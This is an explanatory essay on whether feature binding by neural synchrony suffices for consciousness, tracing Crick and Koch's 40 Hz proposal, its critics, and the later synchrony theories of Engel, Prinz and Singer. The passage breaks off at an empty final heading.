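# Does feature binding by neural synchrony suffice for consciousness?

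## What are feature binding and neural synchrony?

Feature binding joins separately represented features, such as a colour and a shape, into the representation of one object. Neural synchrony occurs when separate neurons or groups of neurons fire in step, to within a few milliseconds. During the 1980s several neuroscientists proposed that the brain binds features by synchronizing the neurons that represent them. Around 1990 some of them suggested that the same synchrony also marks what a person or animal consciously experiences. This second claim is much stronger than the first, since a mechanism could conceivably sort features into objects without anyone being aware of the result.

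### The binding problem

The brain processes a visual scene in many places. Engel's *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness* reports more than thirty distinct visual areas in the monkey's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The neurons in each area respond to particular properties. According to Crick and Koch's *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and those in area V4 to colour and shape. Nobody has found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything we see. Any one object therefore activates neurons in several areas at once.

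This causes no trouble when only one object is in view, but it can with two. A very simple visual system might have four groups of neurons, for "red", "green", "square" and "circle", each of which fires when its feature appears anywhere in view. All four groups fire when the scene contains a red square beside a green circle, and all four also fire when it contains a green square beside a red circle. Because the list of active groups is the same, later stages of the brain could not use it to tell the two scenes apart. This is a minimal example of the binding problem. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg called the underlying difficulty, in which the features of several objects get mixed together, the superposition catastrophe. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, he traces the four-neuron version to Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, who used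 a triangle and a square in the upper and lower halves of the visual field.

People sometimes combine features incorrectly. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, describes an experiment in which Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The main task was to report the digits, and reporting the letters and their colours was secondary. Shown a blue T and a brown R, a participant might report a brown T, having registered both features but paired the colour with the wrong letter. Psychologists call such errors illusory conjunctions.

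An obvious reply is that the brain could use position to tell which features belong together. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the scene in which a stimulus can make it fire, and in the early visual areas these fields are small. If "red" and "square" both come from the left-hand patch, they belong together. The neurophysiologists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon, who became the best-known critics of the synchrony account, think this reply probably works for a colour and an orientation at a single spot. In *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), they argue that the harder problem is joining the parts of an object that covers a wide area or is partly hidden behind another. The four-group example deliberately leaves out position, so it most closely resembles the higher visual areas, where receptive fields are large and a neuron's firing gives less information about where its stimulus is.

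Another solution is to give every combination of features its own neuron, one for red squares, another for green circles and so on. The brain does some of this, and Roelfsema mentions neurons that respond only to red vertical lines. But the brain doesn't have enough neurons to cover every combination, because each new kind of feature multiplies the number of combinations. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of motion need thirty kinds of detector, but they make a thousand combinations. Adding ten sizes raises the number of detectors to forty and the number of combinations to ten thousand.

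Crick and Koch distinguish kinds of binding by how the brain acquires them. Some binding comes from connections laid down by genes and early development, which let a neuron that responds to an oriented line bind the points along it. Long practice binds the strokes of a familiar letter. Neither helps with a combination the viewer has never seen before, such as a purple giraffe. That requires ad hoc binding, which synchrony was proposed to explain. Ad hoc binding is rapid and temporary and has an almost unlimited range, although the brain may manage only a few such bindings at once.

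### Timing as a label

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that in the brain theory of his day, a set of active cells could express which features were present but not how the cells were related, such as whether they represented parts of one object. He proposed that the fine timing of the cells' signals could express these relations. As Shadlen and Movshon explain the scheme, each neuron would convey how well the stimulus suits it by how fast it fires, and which other neurons it currently belongs with by when it fires.

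Binding by synchrony is attractive because the brain doesn't need a new neuron for each combination of features. A "red" neuron can fire in step with "square" neurons at one moment and with "circle" neurons at the next. But the brain does need some way for the timing to have effects. Von der Malsburg supposed that synapses, the junctions between neurons, switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, and that correlations in the neurons' firing control this switching.

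Wolf Singer, whose laboratory in Frankfurt did most to develop the synchrony idea experimentally, argues in *Cortical Dynamics* that a higher firing rate would be a poor way to mark which neurons belong to a group. If two groups were active at once, both would fire faster, and it would be impossible to tell which neurons belonged to which group. The groups could take turns, but cortical neurons fire so sparsely that it might take several hundred milliseconds to see which ones had sped up. Near-simultaneous spikes (a spike is a single electrical pulse from a neuron) can be detected immediately, so groups marked by timing can alternate far more quickly.

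This reasoning requires only correlated firing, not a regular rhythm. Later versions of the theory, from Singer's group and others, tied the correlated firing to gamma oscillations, which are rhythmic neural activity at roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second. The early papers call them 40 Hz oscillations. The temporal binding hypothesis is the general claim, with or without the rhythm, that the brain binds features by synchronizing the neurons that represent them.

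### The two objects at 40 Hz

At 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. Suppose the neurons for "red" and "square" fire together at the start of each cycle, at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the neurons for "green" and "circle" fire half a cycle later, at 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5 milliseconds. All four groups fire equally often. A downstream neuron that responds only when its inputs arrive together would receive red with square, then green with circle, and never red with circle. If the colours in the scene were swapped, "green" would fire with "square" and "red" with "circle", at the same rates as before.

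An oscillation's phase is the point it has reached in its cycle, given as an angle. A full cycle is 360°, so a group that fires *t* milliseconds after the start of a 25-millisecond cycle has a phase of 360° × *t*/25. The "red" and "square" groups have a phase of 0°, and the "green" and "circle" groups have a phase of 180°.

A single number can then measure how closely any set of groups is in step. Draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its angle, and take the average of the arrows. The length of that average is the order parameter, *R*. In symbols,

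*R* = √(*C*² + *S*²),

where *C* is the average of the cosines of the phases and *S* the average of their sines. For "red" and "square", both at 0°, the cosines average 1 and the sines 0, so *R* = 1. For all four groups the cosines are 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the sines are all 0. The arrows cancel and *R* = 0.

| Groups compared | *R*: red square, green circle | *R*: green square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
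| "red" and "square" | 1 | 0 |
| "green" and "circle" | 1 | 0 |
| "red" and "circle" | 0 | 1 |
| "green" and "square" | 0 | 1 |
| all four | 0 | 0 |

The scenes have the same list of active groups, but they now differ in every row except the last, which gives the overall *R*. An overall *R* of 0 can mean either that the groups have formed two synchronized pairs or that none of them are synchronized. For example, four groups at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° also give 0, although no features are bound. An overall *R* of 1 would mean that all four features were bound into a single object. The temporal binding hypothesis requires high synchrony within each object and low synchrony between objects, which a measurement of total synchrony cannot show.

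Real neurons fire less precisely than this. At 40 Hz, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so two groups that fire 5 milliseconds apart are 72° apart in phase, which gives an *R* of about 0.81. Van der Velde and de Kamps put the usual limit for calling spikes synchronous at about 10 milliseconds, or 144°, where *R* is only 0.31. Two groups can be at most 12.5 milliseconds apart in a cycle, so this limit leaves hardly any room for a difference between "same object" and "different object". Shadlen and Movshon conclude that one cycle has space for only a few separate objects.

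The example also assumes that something has already grouped red with square. Shadlen and Movshon argue that temporal binding explains how the brain signals a grouping once it has one, but not how it works out which features go together.

### The recordings from cats

The idea might have remained theoretical without the recordings that Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer published in 1989. They moved bars of light across the field of view of anaesthetized cats and recorded from electrodes in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In their best-known comparison, the two recording sites were about 7 millimetres apart, and the neurons at each site had receptive fields in different parts of the scene.

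The measure was cross-correlation. For every spike at one site, it counts the spikes at the other site at each delay before or after. If the two sites tend to fire at the same moment, the count peaks at a delay of zero.

According to Shadlen and Movshon's summary, the correlation was strongest when one long bar swept across both receptive fields, weaker when two separate but similar bars crossed the fields, one each, and weakest when the two bars moved in opposite directions. Crick and Koch add that the correlated oscillations ran at about 50 Hz. The neurons were the same in all three cases, and each always had a moving bar in its receptive field, but the correlation changed with whether the light in the two fields belonged to one object, as the temporal binding hypothesis predicts.

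This result was striking, but it rested on few cases. Shadlen and Movshon, who think it perhaps did more than any other finding to make the hypothesis prominent, point out that the 1989 paper reports only two such cases from a far larger number of recordings. They also offer a more mundane explanation. Correlation between cortical sites falls with distance, and a long bar, unlike two short ones, excites the neurons in between. Those neurons could help link the sites responding to the bar's two ends, whether or not the brain treats the bar as an object. Many ordinary objects also have contours that point or move in different directions, the same condition in which the correlation declined.

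The cats were also under anaesthetic and made no perceptual judgements, so the recordings cannot show whether they saw one bar or two. Crick and Koch describe the anaesthesia in most such experiments as light and the animals' awareness as unknown, though they note that similar oscillations occur in alert cats. Both recording sites were in one visual area and responded to the same kind of feature, moving edges, so the experiment concerns how the parts of a contour are joined across space, and only by extension how a colour is joined to a shape.

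### Three claims about synchrony

Everything so far can be stated without mentioning consciousness. Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, observe that several standard formulations of the binding problem do not mention it, and they credit Crick and Koch with first building binding explicitly into a theory of consciousness. When the two topics are discussed together, it is easy to confuse different claims, and a few definitions help to prevent that.

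A suffices for B if A never occurs without B, and A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. Being a square suffices for having four sides. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since non-square rectangles also have four sides. A neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal neural activity that together suffices for a particular conscious experience. "Minimal" excludes activity that the experience doesn't require, since otherwise the activity of the whole brain would always qualify. "Together" means that one part of a correlate need not suffice on its own.

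Enthusiasts and critics of synchrony have argued over three claims:

- Synchrony binds features.
- Awareness requires synchrony.
- Synchrony suffices for awareness.

Different evidence would count against each claim. The first is false if the brain groups features by some other means, and Roelfsema, who reviewed the recordings made since 1989, concludes that it does. A single experience without synchrony would refute the second claim, that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. The third, that synchrony is sufficient, would be false if synchrony ever occurred without experience. The third claim does not follow from the first two, even if both are true. Engel, one of the four researchers who made the cat recordings, thinks synchrony may well be one of the necessary conditions of sensory awareness but denies that the data show it is sufficient.

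On a narrower version of the third claim, synchrony suffices for awareness only when it binds features. If neurons synchronized in an unconscious brain without binding features, the broad claim would be false, but the narrower one could still be true. Refuting the narrower claim requires a case in which synchrony binds an object's features but the subject has no experience of the object.

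## How did the 40 Hz proposal get from binding to awareness?

The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch published their theory in 1990, a year after the cat recordings. They started with an older idea from psychology, that people are conscious of what they attend to and hold briefly in memory. They then used synchrony to explain how the brain might do both.

### Attention and short-term memory

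Crick and Koch declined to define consciousness because they thought any early definition would be misleading or too narrow. They concentrated on visual awareness and tentatively assumed that seeing, feeling pain and other forms of consciousness share one basic mechanism, or perhaps a few.

In *When Looking Is Not Seeing*, an article based on a lecture he gave in March 1992, Koch used two search tasks to show why attention might matter for binding in particular. A single green letter among red ones is visible at a glance, however many red ones there are. Finding a red O in a display of Ns and Os takes longer, and doubling the number of other letters roughly doubles the time. The usual explanation is that a viewer looking for two features in the same place must move attention from item to item, taking 30 to 50 milliseconds for each.

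The case for memory came from patients. People with damage to the hippocampus, which lays down new long-term memories, can lose that ability and still seem fully conscious, but Crick and Koch knew of no report of a conscious person who had lost all short-term memory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost nobody loses all short-term memory in the first place. Koch remarks that it is hard to damage and that no known drug blocks it.

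Psychologists divide short-term memory into iconic memory and working memory. Iconic memory holds a great deal of simple visual information, such as orientations and movements, for perhaps half a second or less. Working memory lasts for seconds and holds more abstract information, but only a few items (seven is the figure usually quoted). Crick and Koch thought binding activated working memory.

### From a conspicuous spot to working memory

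Suppose a purple giraffe walks into view. Crick and Koch proposed the following sequence to explain how the brain joins the purple to the giraffe.

Somewhere in the brain, a saliency map records how much each location in the scene differs from its neighbours in colour, motion or depth. The purple patch is the most conspicuous, so its location suppresses the others and draws attention. Signals then travel back to the areas that represent the separate features, such as V4 for colour and MT for motion, and make the neurons that respond to that location oscillate in synchrony at roughly 40 to 70 Hz. Crick and Koch suspected that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with connections to and from most of the cortex, carries these signals. A mathematical analysis by Koch and two colleagues had shown that oscillating neurons synchronize much faster through one central unit than through long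 chains of connections.

The synchronized neurons then affect the rest of the brain more than they would if they fired at random. Spikes that arrive together produce a larger response in the receiving neuron, and a 40 Hz rhythm might set off resonances elsewhere at the same frequency. Finally, the bound object enters working memory, where some or all of its features stay briefly. The oscillations only join the information that neurons already carry about purple and about giraffes.

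Revonsuo and Newman say that Crick and Koch's theory differs from other 40 Hz theories in emphasizing attention, which takes objects one after another. The theory let Crick and Koch explain why people can attend to only a few things at once, assuming that only a few separate oscillations can run side by side without interfering.

Crick and Koch acknowledged a gap in the middle of this sequence. Before the right neurons can oscillate together, the brain has to identify them using what it has learned about objects, and this is "probably not an easy task". Shadlen and Movshon later made the same point against temporal binding in general.

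The evidence for the remaining steps was uneven. Several laboratories had recorded correlated oscillations in the visual cortex, but Crick and Koch left the question of whether the oscillations had anything to do with attention to future research. They called the idea that the oscillations activate working memory "very attractive" but "with no experimental support", and said the neural basis of working memory itself was obscure.

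Koch described an experiment that would test the first of these guesses. A monkey would look at red and green bars, some moving left and some right, and learn to find the odd one out, such as the only red bar moving left. The theory predicts that neurons in V4 and MT that respond to this bar will synchronize. Even a clear success would have supported the theory's account of attention and binding more than its account of consciousness, because the experimenters would have had to infer the monkey's awareness of the bar from its response.

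### Working awareness and fleeting awareness

Crick and Koch used the term "working awareness" for the form of awareness in which attention binds an object's neurons by synchronizing them. They recognized that it couldn't be the whole of visual experience. If people saw only the object they were attending to, vision would be like looking down a tunnel, but the rest of a scene does not seem to vanish while someone looks for a red O.

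They therefore suggested, "very tentatively", a second form, "fleeting awareness", associated with iconic memory. It would take in a large part of the scene at once and fade very quickly. They did not expect it to solve the ad hoc binding problem, because it would contain only features that inborn connections or long practice had already bound. Attention could then pick out some of these features for further processing. They added that fleeting awareness would be hard to study because it is so brief, and that it might not exist.

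If fleeting awareness exists, people are briefly aware of lines, movements and familiar shapes that attention has not bound together, and the theory does not require the neurons responsible to synchronize. Ad hoc binding would then be necessary for working awareness, but not for all awareness. Crick and Koch claimed at most that working awareness, the slower and more vivid of the two forms, requires 40 Hz synchrony, though later writers often credit them with the claim that all awareness does.

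### The argument in numbered steps

Crick and Koch never set out their reasoning as a formal argument. A reconstruction might run like this:

1. An object activates neurons in several visual areas, but we experience it as one thing, so the brain must temporarily make those neurons act as a unit.
2. When the combination of features is new, inborn connections and long practice cannot do this, so the brain needs ad hoc binding.
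3. Attention selects one object at a time and binds its features.
4. It binds them by synchronizing the neurons that respond to the object, at roughly 40 to 70 Hz.
5. The bound object enters working memory, perhaps because the oscillations activate it.
6. We are vividly aware of an object when we attend to it and hold it in working memory.
7. Therefore, when attention synchronizes the neurons that respond to an object and the object enters working memory, we are vividly aware of it.

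Premise 1 mentions experience only as evidence that the brain binds features. Premises 2 to 5 describe a mechanism for sorting and storing information, and all four could be true of a brain that experienced nothing. Premise 6 is the first to concern awareness itself, and it comes from psychology and does not mention synchrony.

The evidence for premise 6 is also weak, because the patients with memory loss suggest, at most, that short-term memory is necessary for consciousness. The argument needs attending to an object and holding it in memory to be sufficient for awareness of it. Crick and Koch themselves give a reason to doubt this. They discuss a monkey trained to remember features of a stimulus, in which about 15 percent of the neurons recorded in one visual area kept firing for ten seconds or more after the stimulus had gone. Nobody knew whether this firing was rhythmic. Crick and Koch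 thought it might not have to be, since people can remember a task well enough without being vividly conscious of it all the time. This implies that working memory can hold information without vivid awareness. A defender could reply that people in this situation are not attending to the task, or that they lack vivid awareness because the oscillation is absent. On the second reply, synchrony would not only put objects into memory but also help to make the difference between what people merely remember and what they experience.

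The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1998) that some premise like the sixth is unavoidable. Because nobody can measure consciousness directly, he says, researchers have to assume some rule for telling which information is conscious before they run any experiment. He calls such a rule a bridging principle. The most common one is that people are conscious of what they can report. His own more general version is that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour, such as talking, pointing and pressing a bar. The search for a neural correlate then has two steps. Researchers assume that consciousness goes with this global availability, and they find by experiment that global availability goes with some neural process. They conclude that consciousness goes with that process.

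On this analysis, 40 Hz oscillations were a promising candidate because they might bind information into working memory, where the rest of the brain could use it. The case for synchrony as a mark of awareness is only as strong as its connection with working memory, which had no experimental support. If synchrony bound an object's features without making the object available to the rest of the brain, Chalmers's two steps would give no reason to think that anyone was aware of the object.

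### Which conditions were supposed to suffice?

Crick and Koch could be read as claiming either that binding alone suffices for awareness or that the whole chain of attention, synchrony and working memory does. The first reading cannot be literally right, because some binding is built into single neurons, and Crick and Koch held that much of the activity in the visual system consists of computations that never reach full awareness. On that reading, they could at most have meant ad hoc binding by synchrony.

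Some of their wording does suggest that awareness is already present when neurons synchronize and that memory is a consequence. They introduce the term "working awareness" directly after describing how attention synchronizes the relevant neurons, and only afterwards "further postulate" that bound objects enter working memory. But the rest of the paper favours the view that awareness requires the whole chain of attention, synchrony and short-term memory. Its introduction states that consciousness "depends crucially on" short-term memory and attention, and its conclusion lists short-term memory first among the essential features of visual awareness.

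The two readings differ only if synchrony binds an object that then fails to enter working memory. Crick and Koch supposed that the features of an attended object would "automatically" stay in memory for a short time. This failure would therefore not occur in a normal waking brain, and they did not need to choose between the readings. The choice matters for brains that are damaged or under anaesthetic, where one step may occur without the others.

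Engel wrote in 1998 that the hypothesis was provocative because it implicitly assumed that its conditions were "not merely necessary, but indeed sufficient" for awareness. Those conditions were the whole chain, in which attention induces synchronous oscillations and these help information enter working memory.

The 1990 paper supports him only in part. The words "depends on", "requirement" and "essential" describe necessary conditions, and Crick and Koch called their theory a programme for research. But they also set out to develop the hypothesis that a certain global activity of neurons "corresponds to" visual awareness, and "corresponds to" normally implies that the activity is sufficient for awareness as well as necessary.

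Koch was more explicit in his lecture, where he said that when someone is aware of an event, all the neurons involved in perceiving it fire in synchrony. Events outside awareness, such as the sound of traffic through a window, also excite neurons, possibly to the same rate, but these neurons do not synchronize. This amounts to a claim that synchrony suffices for awareness, because if neurons never synchronize for events outside awareness, the person must be aware whenever they do. He also said that if the synchronized neurons belong to the pain system, the person feels pain. He still held that awareness requires attention and short-term memory, but he presented synchronized firing as what these are at the level of neurons. He seems to have regarded synchrony and the psychological conditions as two descriptions of one process, and so did not ask what would follow if one occurred without the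 other. He called the step from the recordings to consciousness "a bit of a leap", since the cats were lightly anaesthetized.

In 2003, Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronized firing, such as the 40 Hz oscillations, was a sufficient condition for the neural correlate of consciousness, and they cited their 1990 paper for the earlier view. Engel had therefore been right that they assumed sufficiency. But they mentioned only synchronized firing, not attention or memory, which leaves open whether the full chain might suffice.

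### From how neurons fire to where they are

Crick and Koch had been losing confidence in the proposal for some time. In *The problem of consciousness*, an updated version of a magazine article from September 1992, Crick and Koch (2002) still mention their suggestion that synchronized firing might be the neural correlate of awareness, but add that the fragmentary evidence "does rather little to support such an idea". They suggest two other roles for the oscillations, separating figures from their background and assisting attention. The brain could conceivably do either without any awareness of the result. In *Francis Crick’s Depressing Hypothesis*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes Crick as telling him in person that the theory was "a good, brave, first attempt", but that he doubted it would turn out to be right.

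Crick and Koch (1995), in *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?*, argued from the anatomy of the macaque brain that primates are not directly aware of activity in the primary visual cortex, although they may be aware of activity in other visual areas. If they are right, neurons in a primate's primary visual cortex could synchronize perfectly, and so bind the parts of a contour, but this would not be enough for awareness. The best-known evidence for binding by synchrony had come from the same area in cats.

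In the April 1996 talk on which his paper is based, Chalmers listed two separate proposals by Crick and Koch. One was the 40 Hz oscillations, which he said had "faded away a little". The other, from 1995, was a set of neurons in visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex that send their output to the front of the brain. Interest had moved from how neurons fire to where they are and what they connect to.

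The change is hard to date more exactly. In the introduction to their 1998 review, which Serendip's *Consciousness and Neuroscience* (1999) reproduces, Crick and Koch ask what is special, "if anything", about the way the neurons behind consciousness fire. They had asked the same question, with the same "if anything", in 1990, so the wording doesn't show that they had retreated by 1998.

They also did not point to an experiment that had refuted them. By 2003 they described the extent and importance of synchrony in the cortex as controversial. They had also revised their 1990 assumption that synchronized spikes would have a stronger effect on the neurons that received them. Later calculations suggested that the effect depends on how the spikes influence both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the receiving area, so synchrony could no longer guarantee that signals about an object would reach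 the rest of the brain.

### Competing coalitions

In 2003, Crick and Koch replaced synchrony with an account that starts with what they called essential nodes. A node is a small group of neurons, perhaps a single column of cortex, that expresses one aspect of what a person perceives, such as a direction of motion. Someone who loses all the nodes for colour can no longer consciously see colour. To produce awareness, a node has to join a coalition, a temporary network of nodes whose neurons keep one another active by exciting one another, directly or indirectly. Coalitions compete, and attention biases the competition. A winning coalition lasts for a while, and its activity embodies what the person is conscious of. More than one coalition can win at the same time.

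Inborn and learned binding needs no special mechanism on this account, because it is built into the nodes. When a combination of features is new, separate nodes have to act together, and binding two features just means that their nodes belong to the same coalition. Crick and Koch thought this largely solved the binding problem. A person can see two objects at once if their coalitions use different nodes, but if the coalitions share some nodes, attention has to favour one.

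It is unclear how well this works. A red square beside a green circle would activate the same four nodes as a green square beside a red circle, and only which nodes supported which would differ. The connections between nodes would have to change their influence within a fraction of a second, even for combinations the viewer had never seen. Von der Malsburg had proposed his rapidly switching synapses for this purpose. Crick and Koch had noted in 1990 that nobody had observed such synapses, but they offered nothing as specific in their place.

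If binding is just membership in a coalition, then a coalition that forms but loses has bound its features, even though the person does not become conscious of the object as they would if it had won. So on the 2003 account, binding does not suffice for full awareness. Crick and Koch still thought, however, that the short-lived activity produced by unattended objects might give rise to a fleeting consciousness of its own.

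Synchrony now had a smaller role and was no longer sufficient for awareness. It could make a group of neurons more effective without raising their average firing rate, and so help a new coalition beat competing ones. Once a coalition had won, it might be able to sustain itself without synchrony, at least for a time. If the scene was very simple, such as a single bar in an otherwise empty field, there might be no serious competition and therefore no synchrony. In such cases, synchrony was not necessary for awareness.

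The single bar is an awkward example because one long moving bar produced the strongest correlation in the cat recordings of 1989. In a related recording that Koch showed in his lecture, two sites less than a millimetre apart oscillated in step while a cat looked at one bar of light on a dark background. If synchrony exists to help coalitions compete, it should have been least needed in these cases. Crick and Koch wrote only that synchrony might be absent in such a case, so the recordings do not contradict them. But the recordings do suggest that synchrony in the visual cortex has causes other than competition.

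The new account also left open what distinguishes a winning coalition from the others. Crick and Koch supposed that neural activity has to cross some threshold to become conscious and then stay above it for a time. They still considered some form of synchronized firing a candidate for the activity above the threshold, along with a sustained high rate of firing, firing in bursts, and the firing of special neurons that project to the front of the brain.

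## What do other synchrony theories require besides binding?

While Crick and Koch were losing confidence in synchrony, several other researchers built theories of consciousness around it. Nearly all of them think that awareness of an object requires more than binding its features, but they disagree about what else it requires. Two critics, Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels, think that awareness comes before binding.

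### Synchrony as a way of selecting signals

Crick and Koch supposed in 1990 that synchronized spikes influence the rest of the brain more than scattered ones do. Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999), in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, propose that synchrony binds signals and, through this greater influence, simultaneously selects them for awareness.

Crick and Koch placed attention before synchrony, but Engel and colleagues argue that the brain has to bind an object's parts, and separate the object from its surroundings, before attention can select it.

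Engel describes an experiment in which researchers applied electrical pulses to two sites in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Stimulating either site alone made the eyes jump in a particular direction. When the pulses at the two sites coincided, the eyes made a jump that was the average of the two separate jumps. When the pulses at one site came 5 or 10 milliseconds after those at the other, the jump had the same direction but was about twice as large, as if the brain had added the two movements. The timing of the signals therefore changed their effect, but the selection theory needs synchrony to increase their influence, and here the synchronous pulses produced the smaller movement.

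Following Crick and Koch, Engel lists three prerequisites for sensory awareness: attention, working memory and structured representation, which is the capacity to represent how things are related (for example, that the red belongs to the square). He thinks all three depend on binding, but binding could be necessary for them without being sufficient. Attention may require bound objects, for example, but most bound objects still go unattended. Engel and colleagues accordingly claim at most that synchrony is necessary, and they allow that other factors matter, such as firing rates in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

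They also deny holding the "40-Hz thesis" that the philosopher Ian Gold attributed to them. On their view, synchrony is the essential feature, and neurons can synchronize without a regular rhythm. Gamma oscillations matter because they may be particularly good at synchronizing neurons that are far apart.

Engel and colleagues argue that awareness requires binding because perceiving something consciously always means being aware of relations between the things one perceives. This is plausible for someone looking at a red square beside a green circle, but less obvious for someone looking into an evenly lit red fog, who sees one colour and no objects.

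Synchrony might be necessary for consciousness without explaining it. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle pointed out that the brain also needs glucose and oxygen to produce awareness, yet nobody thinks they explain it. Engel and colleagues agreed that their recordings could not rule out this possibility. A decisive experiment would abolish synchrony without changing anything else about the neurons' activity, which they thought unlikely to happen soon in any vertebrate. They cited work on insects in which drugs blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates, and the insects became worse at telling stimuli apart. This is evidence that synchrony plays a causal role in discrimination, which may not need awareness.

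### What working memory has to do

Crick and Koch had supposed that a synchronized object enters working memory automatically. James Newman and Anthony Grace proposed that it must first pass through a gate. As Revonsuo and Newman summarize the proposal, 40 Hz oscillations are a plausible way for the cortex to bind features rapidly, but binding is only a preliminary step. Structures beneath the cortex then control the gate, which admits some bound representations to working memory and filters out their competitors. The admitted representations make up the stream of consciousness.

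Binding and gating run at different speeds. Newman and Grace suggest that the gating may appear as synchronous oscillations below 10 Hz. Each of those cycles lasts more than 100 milliseconds, long enough for more than four cycles at 40 Hz. Suppose a purple giraffe is standing in front of a green tree. One group of neurons might bind the giraffe's features and another the tree's, cycle after cycle, while the gate admits only the giraffe. The tree would then be bound but never reach the stream of consciousness.

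On Newman and Grace's theory, this happens all the time in healthy, waking brains, so binding is not enough for something to enter the stream of consciousness. But their claim is about the consciousness that characterizes working memory. If people also have a more fleeting awareness of things outside working memory, as Crick and Koch tentatively suggested, the viewer might still be dimly aware of the tree.

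The philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory requires less of working memory. His 2012 book *The Conscious Brain* builds on the linguist Ray Jackendoff's idea that consciousness belongs to a middle level of perception. Early stages of vision register fragments, such as short edges. Late stages recognize a chair as a chair from any side. Intermediate stages represent whole contours and surfaces from a particular point of view. Prinz thinks these intermediate representations match experience, in which we see the chair from one side, at a certain distance.

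Prinz holds that we are conscious when, and only when, neurons that represent something at this intermediate level fire in gamma synchrony and thereby make it available to working memory. "Available" means that working memory could take the representation up, whether or not it does. Prinz has good reason to require only availability, because people can see the difference between far more shades of blue than they can remember even for a few seconds. If awareness required storage, nobody could be aware of the finer differences.

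Unlike Engel and colleagues, Prinz claims to have found a sufficient condition for consciousness, but synchrony is only part of it. Neurons that plan a movement could synchronize in the gamma range without meeting the condition, because they represent nothing at the intermediate level of perception. The condition also doesn't mention binding features. A synchronized population that represented only an expanse of blue could satisfy it, while a bound representation of an object would fail if it were unavailable to working memory. Gamma synchrony matters to Prinz mainly because it gives working memory access to intermediate-level representations.

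### Synchrony between distant areas

Engel and colleagues suspected that consciousness requires synchrony over long distances, and Singer later made this idea central to his theory. In *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*, Singer (2015) observes that oscillations and synchrony are as much a part of the brain's ordinary work as changes in firing rate. If synchrony accompanies nearly everything the brain does, its presence alone can't distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. He proposes the extent, precision and stability of synchrony as more specific indicators.

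Local synchrony, within one small patch of brain, now has the modest role of making signals stand out and helping them spread through the cortex. Singer denies that it is itself a correlate of consciousness. He relies on experiments in which people saw words on some trials and missed them on others. Local synchrony was similar whether or not people saw the word, but long-range synchrony, between distant areas, differed.

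Singer holds that conscious experience arises only if the brain binds information spread over many areas into a single "meta-representation". This representation has no single location because it consists of the distributed activity itself. Passing the information to areas that control action is not enough. The brain could use an obstacle's position to steer a person around it, but on his account the person would not experience the obstacle unless its position also became part of the meta-representation.

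In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Singer (2019) argues that when widely separated processes combine, the human language areas almost inevitably join in, because they are strongly connected to the areas for perception and action. People can therefore report what they are conscious of, but Singer does not require this ability, and animals without language can meet his condition.

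Synchrony across the whole brain creates a difficulty that synchrony within a single area does not. All of a person's experiences at a given time seem to belong together. If synchrony joins them, then everything the person is conscious of should be in synchrony. But on the temporal binding hypothesis, features in synchrony belong to one object, so someone conscious of a red square and a green circle should see a single object that is red, green, square and circular.

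One solution is to distinguish synchrony from coherence. Two groups of neurons are coherent if their phase difference stays the same from cycle to cycle, whatever that difference is. Coherence can be measured with arrows, as the order parameter *R* was. Each cycle gets one arrow, whose angle is the phase difference, and the length of the average arrow, *P*, measures coherence.

In the example of the red square and the green circle, "red" and "green" are 180° apart in every cycle, so all the arrows point the same way and *P* = 1. The two groups are perfectly coherent although they are never in step (*R* = 0). If "green" drifted through all possible phases relative to "red", *P* would fall to about 0.

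A brain could use the same phase to mark features of one object, and a constant phase difference to mark objects that belong to the same experience. Singer (2025) allows for this in *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy*. He writes that synchrony or "other signatures of coherence in phase space" express how the contents of consciousness are related, and suggests that firing strength represents the features while the varying phases represent the relations between them. Feature binding and the unity of experience would then depend on different timing relations, so a recording of high coherence between distant areas would not reveal which features the brain had assigned to which object.

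Singer's condition faces a problem with duration too. In *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?*, a commentary on Singer's 2015 paper, Valdas Noreika notes that when a person becomes aware of something, widespread gamma synchrony lasts only a fraction of a second, but the awareness lasts longer. He concludes that this synchrony helps bring new contents into consciousness but cannot keep them there. Singer largely agrees, and suggests that brief bursts of gamma synchrony update the contents while slower theta oscillations (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) maintain them. If so, gamma synchrony is necessary at most for the start of each new experience.

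Noreika also argues that widespread gamma synchrony is not sufficient, because it increases during tasks as different as mental rotation and looking at unpleasant pictures. This argument is less convincing, since the people doing these tasks were awake and conscious throughout, so the increases are not cases of synchrony without awareness. The increases do show that the amount of synchrony can vary for reasons that have little to do with whether someone is conscious.

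It is hard to say whether Singer believes that large-scale synchrony is sufficient for consciousness. His 2015 formula uses "only if", which gives a necessary condition. *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a Closer to Truth summary that his collaborator, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, checked in July 2025, raises the stronger possibility that the sense of presence in experience is just what it feels like for large neural systems to synchronize. If experience and large-scale synchrony were identical, neither could occur without the other. However, the summary presents this idea as a question, and Singer acknowledges that most if not all of the evidence for the leading theories, including his own, is correlational.

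### Resonance with the right partner

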